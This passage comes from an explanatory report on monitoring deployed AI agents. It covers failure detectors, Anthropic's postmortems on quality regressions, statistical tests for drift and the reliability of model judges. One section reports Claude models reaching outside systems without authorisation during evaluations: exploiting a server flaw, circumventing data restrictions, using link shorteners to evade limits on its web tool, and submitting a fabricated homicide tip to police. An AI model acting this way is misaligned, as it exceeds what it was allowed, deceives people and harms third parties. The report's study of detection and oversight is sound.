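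Text distance was sensitive to which model played the customer. It scored 0.805 with GPT-4o but 0.547 with an open model, even though the agent's settings were the same. Activations scored 0.781 and 0.810 in the same comparison. An operator who tests a text monitor on simulated customers may therefore get quite different results with real ones.

The judge read each complete transcript and had to say whether the run had failed. It answered yes for 99% of runs. To give it a fairer chance, Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability the judge assigned to that answer, but the ranking was no better than guessing. A successful run can end with the same polite transfer as a failed one, and the judge could not look at the database. Naagarajan and Streif tried only one judge with one prompt for detection, so the result is weak evidence about judges in general, which other researchers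 have tested more widely.

Many of the failed runs contained a visible sign of trouble, such as a tool error. When the researchers dropped every run with a tool error and pooled runs from both stages, 73 failures and 62 successes remained. On these, activations scored 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720), which is not far above chance. This is the most relevant figure for an operator who already checks for tool errors.

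### How much 64 successes can support

The baseline needs little data. On the earlier corpus, activations scored 0.842 with a baseline of 21 successful runs and 0.803 with only three, though these figures are slightly inflated because the baseline included some of the runs it scored. When failures made up 30% of the supposedly trusted set, the activation score barely changed, since most steps in a failed run are normal, but text distance fell from 0.857 to 0.753.

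Setting the threshold and measuring the detector take more data. With 64 trusted runs, the six or seven most unusual ones determine the 10% threshold. Even if all 64 were independent, the true false-alarm rate on new good runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The 21 successful runs in the earlier corpus were too few to show whether activations or text distance worked better.

SILENT-Bench could not repeat the test with other model families because only Llama succeeded often enough on τ-bench to supply a baseline. It instead used seven sets of arithmetic and financial questions, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer. Activations beat text distance on six of the seven sets, but they beat transcript length on four, tied on one and lost on two.

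Failures made up 87% of the earlier corpus, so Naagarajan and Streif recalculated precision for more realistic failure rates. The combined detector, set to flag 10% of good runs, caught 63% of failures. Its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. Halving the false alarms raises these figures to 38% and 10%, but the detector then misses a few more failures. They conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review rather than replace it. They also want its alerts kept in the audit trail, because an operator could use a detector that is easy to run to find failed runs and quietly discard them.

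### Naming the step that went wrong

Developers who know that a run failed also want to know where it failed. Naagarajan and Streif had the detector pick the step with the largest z and compared it with a rule that always picks the last step. This rule is content-blind, meaning it uses only the length of the run.

| Failed runs | Always the last step | Largest z |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, airline | 67% | 31% |
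| Llama 8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 8B, retail | 96% | 12% |

The rule wins because of how the researchers labelled the failures. They define the decisive step as the one that makes the goal impossible to reach, such as irreversibly cancelling the wrong reservation. To find it, they replayed each failed run and checked at every point whether the correct actions could still produce the right final database. Of the 596 failures in the main corpus, only 66 (11%) had such a step. For the other 530, the convention is to label the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

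On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best content-blind rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with an expected 42.5% for picking a step at random. The labelling convention, under which a run with no decisive action counts as going wrong where the agent gives up, also explains much of the judges' poor performance. On the 8B airline runs, the Mistral judge named the labelled step in 41% of cases, and in 85% once the prompt explained this convention.

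Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that ignores content. On this measure, a method that only guesses late steps scores zero. They tested 30 combinations of method and benchmark this way. Six convincingly beat the rule, and all six used a judge to find the first error in a mathematical solution.

Whether a method beats a simple rule can depend on the rule chosen. Who&When is a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. In one part of it, the best method in the original paper found the faulty step 25.4% of the time. That is better than always naming the first step (15.9%) but slightly worse than always naming the second (26.0%). RAFFLES, a later system, reached 51.6%, so it must be using the content of the runs.

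### Hard tasks and bad runs

A detector should have to beat a simple rule based on task difficulty, as well as rules based on step count and transcript length, because it can score well by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate, without looking at the run itself, achieves an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score.

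In one large collection of coding runs, such a predictor reached 0.945 overall. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that monitors that read the first few steps of a run did little better than chance when the comparison included only attempts at the same task by the same model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reported similar results for another set of coding runs. Task difficulty alone scored 0.92, while predictors that read the unfinished run scored about 0.62. Adding those predictors to task difficulty and the model's general ability did not measurably improve predictions.

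Part of SILENT-Bench's AUROC of 0.787 could likewise come from recognising tasks that the agent can pass, including those that need no action. The benchmark has 660 runs, four for each of 165 tasks. When Naagarajan and Streif scored a successful run, they removed that run from the baseline, but their procedure does not call for removing other successes on the same task. They also do not report an AUROC within tasks. Comparing successful and failed attempts only within the same task would settle the question, although few tasks may have both.

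Knowing which tasks are hard helps an operator choose runs to review, but an operator deciding whether to stop a run needs to know whether that particular run is likely to fail. In simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

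The same researchers found that failures become harder to predict as agents improve. Across 17 models, a predictor based on visible behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Llama-3.1-8B, which failed nine runs in ten, may be unusually easy to monitor.

### Operators who cannot read activations

Most businesses use the strongest models through an interface that returns text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access, meaning that the user can query the model and see its outputs but not its weights or activations. Wang's Nautilus Compass monitors prompts because users of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini do not have the weights that activation monitoring requires. For operators with black-box access, Naagarajan and Streif's procedure drops the activations and keeps tool errors and text distance. On their main corpus,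 though, text distance did worse than counting steps.

An open model's activations might substitute for the closed model's. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a detector on about 100 successful runs, using activations from the open model Qwen3.5-27B. They then passed transcripts of failed GPT-4o runs through Qwen and used its activations to look for the faulty step. The detector ranked steps with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.584 for GPT-5 reading the transcripts. Every GPT-4o run in this test had failed, so the test does not show whether Qwen's activations can separate failed GPT-4o runs from successful ones.

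*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that uses data the operator can already see, such as the text of each step, the tools called and their results. The monitor learns only from healthy runs and, like the SILENT-Bench detector, takes its threshold from a quantile of their scores. It worked poorly outside the setting it had learned from. After calibration on a Qwen agent, it scored 0.527 on a Llama agent doing the same tasks and flagged 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration on the Llama agent's runs, it scored 0.885.

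Dubey also compared the monitor with a few fixed checks. One uses the tool results the agent received to recalculate any total it states, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. On the first set of runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 good runs. The two checks together caught 96% of failures and flagged no good runs. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in that set, so a second set of 120 runs on new tasks is the fairer test. The unchanged checks caught 93% of failures there and flagged none of the 64 good runs.

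## Changes that were noticed late: Anthropic's reports of 2025 and 2026

Some faults make every run slightly more likely to fail, while others ruin only a small share of runs. Some runs also failed before the fault, so no single bad run reveals the change. Anthropic has taken weeks to notice such faults, even though it controls its models, its servers and much of the software around them.

### Three server faults in August 2025

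In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the model.

From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was sticky, so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted, while others saw normal performance throughout. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it did not reach all of the company's own platforms until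 16 September.

On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips gave high probabilities to some tokens that should have been very unlikely. The answer to an English question could contain a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The error affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The last fault was in the code that picks each token. Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and chooses at random among the likelier ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the likeliest candidate, because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and gave different results for which candidate that was. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding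 a fault in a fast approximate method of finding the top candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

That fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together), and it could appear or disappear when an engineer switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4.

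Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. These checks did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a broken line, reads the error and corrects it still passes the test, though its run gets longer. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They restrict when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the answers they needed to reproduce a fault. The complaints they received described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

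Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, a test for unexpected characters, and tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the production system. Testing in production matters most for the routing fault, because a test on a correctly configured server could not have found it.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

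Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model and its API (the interface through which other software calls it) were unaffected this time. Three changes to the product around the model had caused the trouble:

| Change | In effect | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shortened delays, but users found the agent less intelligent |
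| Clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Removed the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn, instead of once |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Reduced the quality of the agent's coding |

Anthropic lowered the effort as a deliberate trade-off. In its tests the change had reduced intelligence only slightly, and the company reversed it because users preferred the slower setting.

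Clearing old reasoning was meant to make sessions cheaper to resume after an hour idle. But once a session had been idle that long, a bug made the software discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The faulty code had passed human and automated review and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. Few tests leave a session idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave two of its models the faulty code and related code to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

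The length limits had gone through several weeks of internal testing with no drop in the chosen evaluations. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. A senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". LeadDev, a trade publication, objected that Anthropic took seven weeks to explain the decline, and argued that developers need a signal during an incident. Anthropic had been investigating since early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model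 whenever the Claude Code prompt changes, and has promised slower rollouts and to have more staff use the same version as customers.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic was also late to notice harmful actions in its own tests. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

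Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for such cases. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it relied on an agent's search, which missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, which had happened seven months earlier, in January.

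Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four known incidents is limited evidence that the search would find unknown ones. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. False alarms are also a problem at this scale. If the reviewing model wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have about 9,200 false alarms to read.

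### The false police tip

Less severe cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts them in four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

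The sensitive form collected tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the submission to 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message from Anthropic's report. The police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

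*Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, cites two further dates from the police statement, 28 September and 7 October. It counts 81 days from the tip to 7 October, and nine days from 28 September to 7 October. These counts suggest that Anthropic found the run on 28 September and the police learned of it on 7 October. If so, detection took 72 days and notification took another nine.

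The run was easy to overlook. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so a check for breaches of those prohibitions might have passed the run. Nobody outside complained, because the police site's filter marked the tip as spam before it reached detectives, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports. The police had an independent record of the message but no reason to look at it.

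Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, added in August, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. A run whose assigned task was to use real websites might not have triggered it. After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

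A single false tip is serious enough to count as an incident, so the remedy is a better search, but a decline in quality has to be assessed statistically.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

Anthropic says in both of its accounts of declining quality that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Some variation is expected because the model picks tokens at random and the mix of customers' requests changes from day to day.

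An operator can measure this variation by comparing the agent's daily results over a period without changes. Suppose the online shop's refund agent completes 1,000 runs a day and 1% of them fail. If the runs are independent, the daily number of failures will average 10, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. Most days will have between 4 and 16 failures. If the shop's real counts have a standard deviation of 5, something besides chance is varying, perhaps the mix of requests. Detecting a given change will then take about 2.5 times as many runs.

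The number of runs needed in each period, before and after a suspected change, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change, known as its power. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.024675 / 0.000025, or about 7,700 runs in each period. The shop would need nearly eight days of data on each side of the change, and a shop with 100 runs a day would need about 77 days.

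If the shop already knows its ordinary failure rate precisely from a long, stable history, it needs only about 3,500 recent runs. It has to count failures the same way throughout, because a new judge can change the measured rate even if the agent stays the same.

The same formula shows why the routing fault was so hard to see at first. Suppose that 1% of correctly routed requests fail and 21% of misrouted ones do. (These two rates are invented, while the shares of misrouted requests are Anthropic's.)

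| Share misrouted | Overall failure rate | Requests needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, from 5 August | 1.16% | 65,000 |
| 16%, in the worst hour | 4.2% | 380 |

Splitting the data would have helped far more than collecting more of it. If the log records which group of servers handled each request, an engineer can compare the 1% and 21% rates directly, which takes about 35 requests from each group. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, it takes about 4,400 requests to get 35 misrouted ones. Customers can't make this split unless the provider tells them which servers handled their requests, but they can split their own data by model version, tool or type of task.

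### Testing every day

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the shop tests each day's runs separately against its known baseline, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰) and can expect about 18 a year. If it tests the accumulated total each day instead, the chance grows more slowly, because each total includes the previous one, but it still reaches about 25% after 20 tests. To limit false alarms, Rath's Agent Stability Index requires three low windows in a row, but Rath doesn't calculate how many false alarms remain.

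A control chart, a method from factory quality control, uses wider limits, usually three standard deviations from the average. The shop's upper limit would be 10 + 3 × 3.1, or about 19.4, so a day with 20 failures would raise an alarm. An unchanged agent reaches 20 about once in 300 days. After a rise to 1.5%, each day has about a 12% chance of reaching 20, so detection takes eight days on average. The chart checks each day separately, so a week with 15 failures every day would raise no alarm.

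Sequential tests accumulate the evidence instead. In one version, the shop starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each failed run and by 0.995 after each successful one. These factors are 0.015/0.010 and 0.985/0.990, the probability of each result at a failure rate of 1.5% divided by its probability at 1.0%. A day with 10 failures multiplies the score by about 0.4, and a day with 15 multiplies it by 3. If the shop raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks the score. When the failure rate is 1.5% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 2,900 runs on average.

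This suits a test that begins with a software update. In a test that has been running for months, normal days will have pushed the score close to zero, so it will take a long time to rise after a real change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then eventually happen, and the operator chooses how often. With the alarm set at 250, the shop would have one about every 290 days, much like the control chart, but would detect the rise to 1.5% in a little over four days instead of eight.

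These figures are valid only if the runs are independent and the baseline is accurate. If the shop's ordinary failure rate is really 1.3%, the score drifts upwards and will eventually trigger an alarm even though nothing has changed.

### Testing each update

A regression suite, the fixed set of test tasks that an operator reruns at each update, is usually small. Suppose the old version solves 350 of 500 tasks (70%) and the new one solves 335 (67%). If the two versions had been tested on unrelated sets of tasks, a drop of this size could easily be due to chance.

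Because both versions attempt the same tasks, the operator can ignore those that both solve or both fail. Suppose the old version alone solves 30 tasks and the new version alone solves 15. If the versions were equally good, each of those 45 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With 60 and 45, the drop would still be 15 tasks, but the probability would be about 17%. Running the old version twice shows how many tasks change result by chance, and repeating each task several times reduces the noise.

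A suite also has to reproduce the conditions in which customers work. A suite that ran without an hour's pause, or that called the model directly instead of through Claude Code, would have missed Anthropic's reasoning bug. Prompt changes need testing as much as new models do, since two added sentences about length were enough to affect coding.

### Has the model behind an API changed?

To detect an unannounced change by the provider, a customer can send the same prompts at intervals and test whether the answers still follow the same distribution:

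1. Collect, say, 20 answers to a prompt in each of two periods.
2. Measure how much each pair of answers differs, for example by the share of words they do not have in common.
3. Double the average difference between answers from different periods, then subtract the average difference within each period.
4. Shuffle the 40 answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the result each time.

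If the average difference is 0.42 between periods, 0.36 within the first and 0.38 within the second, the result is 2 × 0.42 − 0.36 − 0.38 = 0.10. If only 12 of 1,000 random shuffles give 0.10 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Comparing these takes fewer calls, because a probability carries more information than one sampled token, but the probabilities can also vary slightly between identical requests.

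A positive result shows that the answers have changed, but the customer still needs a regression suite to find out whether they are better or worse. A negative result is weak evidence against rare faults. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, about eight of 1,000 test calls would have been misrouted. Because routing was sticky, a test that sent all its calls in one session could have missed the fault, so spreading the calls over different sessions and times of day is safer.

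## How model judges score, and how 21 of them compared with human labels

Control charts and regression suites use failure counts, so operators must first determine which runs failed. When they cannot check this with code, they often use a model judge, whose errors affect the failure count.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 grade chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-part questions, and reported that it agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, most of them much newer than GPT-4, and concluded that such agreement figures greatly overstate how well judges discriminate. Their measurements are useful, but their main comparison appears to be between two figures that cover different items.

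### From prompt to verdict

A judge's prompt contains the task, the output, a list of criteria (the rubric) and instructions on how to reply. In single-output scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either method can include a reference answer, which helps when a wrong but confident answer might mislead the judge. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved each problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference, it accepted three.

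Monitoring mostly uses single-output scoring, because a deployed agent normally produces one run per request and there is nothing to compare it with. The rubric can ask for one overall score or for a separate verdict on each criterion. A short rubric for the online shop's refund agent might look like this:

| Criterion | The run passes if |
|---|---|
| Status | The final message describes the refund as the last tool result does: paid, pending or refused |
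| Amount | The refund equals the price the customer paid for the item |
| Approval | No refund above $50 went out without a recorded approval |
| Tone | The message acknowledges the problem and does not blame the customer |

The prompt would tell the judge to quote the relevant trace entry for each criterion and then answer "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell". The kettle run fails on status, because the message said the money was on its way when the tool had returned `pending_approval`, but it passes the other three criteria. Averaging the criteria would give it 75%, so the shop should count a failure on status as a failure of the whole run. A judge asked to rate the run from 1 to 10 might well give it a high score because the message is so courteous.

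The judge replies in text, and a program extracts the verdict, usually by looking for a fixed label. If the label is missing, for instance because the reply hit its length limit, what the program does next can change the results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Debate seemed to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and the researchers had not stored the raw replies, so they could not say how much of the gain came from the debate. A monitoring program that recorded unreadable verdicts as passes would hide failures. The shop should record them as missing and keep the raw replies.

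An operator can also put the same question to one judge several times, or to several judges, and take the average score or the majority verdict.

### Correcting agreement for chance

To check a judge, an operator compares its verdicts with human labels. The simplest measure is the share of items on which the two match, but some matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

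Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at its usual rate but without regard to the item. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the detector that the shop tested on 100 hand-reviewed runs was a judge. Staff found 10 bad runs, and the judge flagged 17, of which 8 were bad. Staff and the judge agree on 8 bad runs and 81 good ones, so pₒ is 0.89. By chance, they would both call a run bad with probability 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.017 and both call it good with probability 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.747, so pₑ is 0.764. Then κ = (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53.

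A judge that passed every run would match the staff on 90% of runs, slightly more than this one, but its κ would be 0. The Mistral judge in the SILENT-Bench experiment, which marked nearly every run as a failure, also matched about 90% of the labels, because about 90% of the runs had failed.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026, using models from nine providers. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. Where a model normally reasons at length before answering, they generally switched that off or limited it. All three benchmarks use pairwise comparison:

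| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label records | Range of κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer a human expert preferred, or a tie | 0.376–0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.271–0.875 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer is the "chosen" one of a chosen and a rejected answer | 0.616–0.898 |

The best judges did very well on objective items. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a κ of 0.875 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.841. The weakest judge, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 0.271. These results may understate what judges can do now, because the newest of the 21 models came out in March 2026 and several might have scored higher with full reasoning.

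A judge's rank depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench.

Many smaller shifts could be due to sampling error. On MT-Bench, the κ values of neighbouring judges differ by 0.006 on average, and each has a sampling error of about ±0.03. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so its errors are larger, about ±0.05 for the best judges and ±0.10 for the weakest. Those errors are too large to rank Claude Opus 4.6 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Llama's κ of 0.283 is far below theirs. An operator who needs a judge to check facts therefore shouldn't choose one by its score on a preference test.

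### The gap on MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement exceeded its κ by 33.8 to 41.3 points on a 100-point scale. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They write that 85% agreement on this benchmark corresponds to a κ of about 0.48.

Chance correction alone does not produce a gap that large. The raw agreement figure leaves out every pair that the human called a tie. The κ figure apparently includes those pairs, since the paper explains it in terms of three labels: A, B and tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest gap, shows how much this could matter:

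| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement, leaving out human ties | 0.849 |
| κ on the same pairs, if A and B are equally common | 0.70 |
| Published κ | 0.511 |

Correcting for chance on the same pairs accounts for about 15 of the 33.8 points. Ties are the most likely explanation for the other 19. If the three labels are equally common and κ covers every pair, a κ of 0.511 corresponds to 67% raw agreement. The judge would then have matched the humans on 85% of the pairs with a winner but only about a third of the ties.

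RewardBench supports this reading. It has no ties, and the standard chance correction for two equally common labels reproduces every judge's published κ to within about four points. Norman and colleagues argue instead that MT-Bench's balanced labels raise chance agreement. But chance agreement is 1/3 with three equally common labels and 1/2 with two, so at the same raw agreement the correction should be smaller on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let anyone settle the question by calculating raw agreement and κ on the same pairs.

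In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes when ties were excluded but only 66% when they were included. Two human experts agreed with each other on 81% to 82% of votes without ties and 63% to 67% with them. If the three labels were equally common, the experts' agreement with ties would correspond to a κ of about 0.45 to 0.50, close to that of the best of the 21 judges. A low κ on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge is poor, because people also often disagree about whether two answers are equally good.

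How often a judge declares a tie also depends on the model and its instructions. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a GPT-4.1 judge declared ties in only 4.25% of single-question comparisons and often picked a winner where people had not. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports that a prompt requiring a tie whenever the final answers matched produced only ties.

### Order and length

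Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge should pick the answer in the first position half the time, so they measured bias as the distance from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position by about 69% to 31%.

Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge, scoring 0.992 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 on this measure but had a position bias of 0.125. The paper calls this a "consistency–bias paradox", but bias can itself make a judge consistent. A judge that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly, so repeat tests alone cannot show that a judge is right.

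An average near zero can also hide order effects. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs when the order was reversed, but its position bias was only 0.020 because changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Some of those verdicts would have changed on a repeat in the same order, since its repeat agreement was 0.888. The share of verdicts that change when the order is reversed is still more informative than position bias. On JudgeBench, that share was about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 38% for GPT-4o-mini.

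*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell position bias from random error. If a judge sees a pair of answers in both orders and picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. In the paper's test of four open model families, Gemma 2 picked different winners for 78.8% of pairs, so it must often have chosen by position. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

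In the 21-judge study, the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was very low, below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one rubric. The figures are also surprisingly low, since even a fair judge would show some correlation if the better answers tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues tested length more directly by padding answers with harmless filler. On their measure, bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge and roughly 0.13 for the better ones, so ignoring length would be premature.

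### Asking the same judge again

A judge's average score can be stable while its individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts in three runs, with the same answers, instructions and model version and a temperature of 0. The average scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but the verdict (win, loss or tie) differed between any two runs on an average of 21.2% of prompts. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the average score.

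Outcomes changed most often in close calls. When the judge had rated the answers exactly equal, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one. This may explain why GPT-4.1 appeared much more consistent in the 21-judge study, where its repeat agreement on MT-Bench was 0.955. MT-Bench includes answers from models of very different quality, while Yorke compared two models that scored almost the same. In monitoring, a judge's verdict should therefore stay the same on clear failures but may change on borderline runs.

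When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions, about seven points more than reruns alone would explain, though the average score barely changed. In another version, which also left out several other instructions, the judge gave only its verdict, without reasoning first. Only 5.6% of its verdicts then changed on a rerun, far fewer than before, but ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and the average score fell by about four points. There was no evidence that these more consistent verdicts were more accurate.

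*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a judge's scores can become more consistent across repeated calls while becoming more sensitive to rewording, or the reverse. Larger models tend to be less sensitive to wording when they score text, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026).

Lowering the temperature removes much of the randomness in a judge's verdicts, but not all of it. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the one the judge gave most often for that pair. At a temperature of 0, 2.8% of one model's verdicts and 7.9% of the other's did. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

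Yagubyan also calculated how many votes a stable verdict takes. At a temperature of 1, a single vote matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time. Three votes raised this to roughly 90% and 11 votes to 95%, although 50 votes were too few for the hardest pairs. These percentages measure how often a judge agrees with its own usual answer, so if that answer is wrong, adding votes makes the judge give the wrong answer more consistently.

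### Votes that go wrong together

Majority voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. If the errors of k votes have an average correlation ρ, the votes are worth about this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

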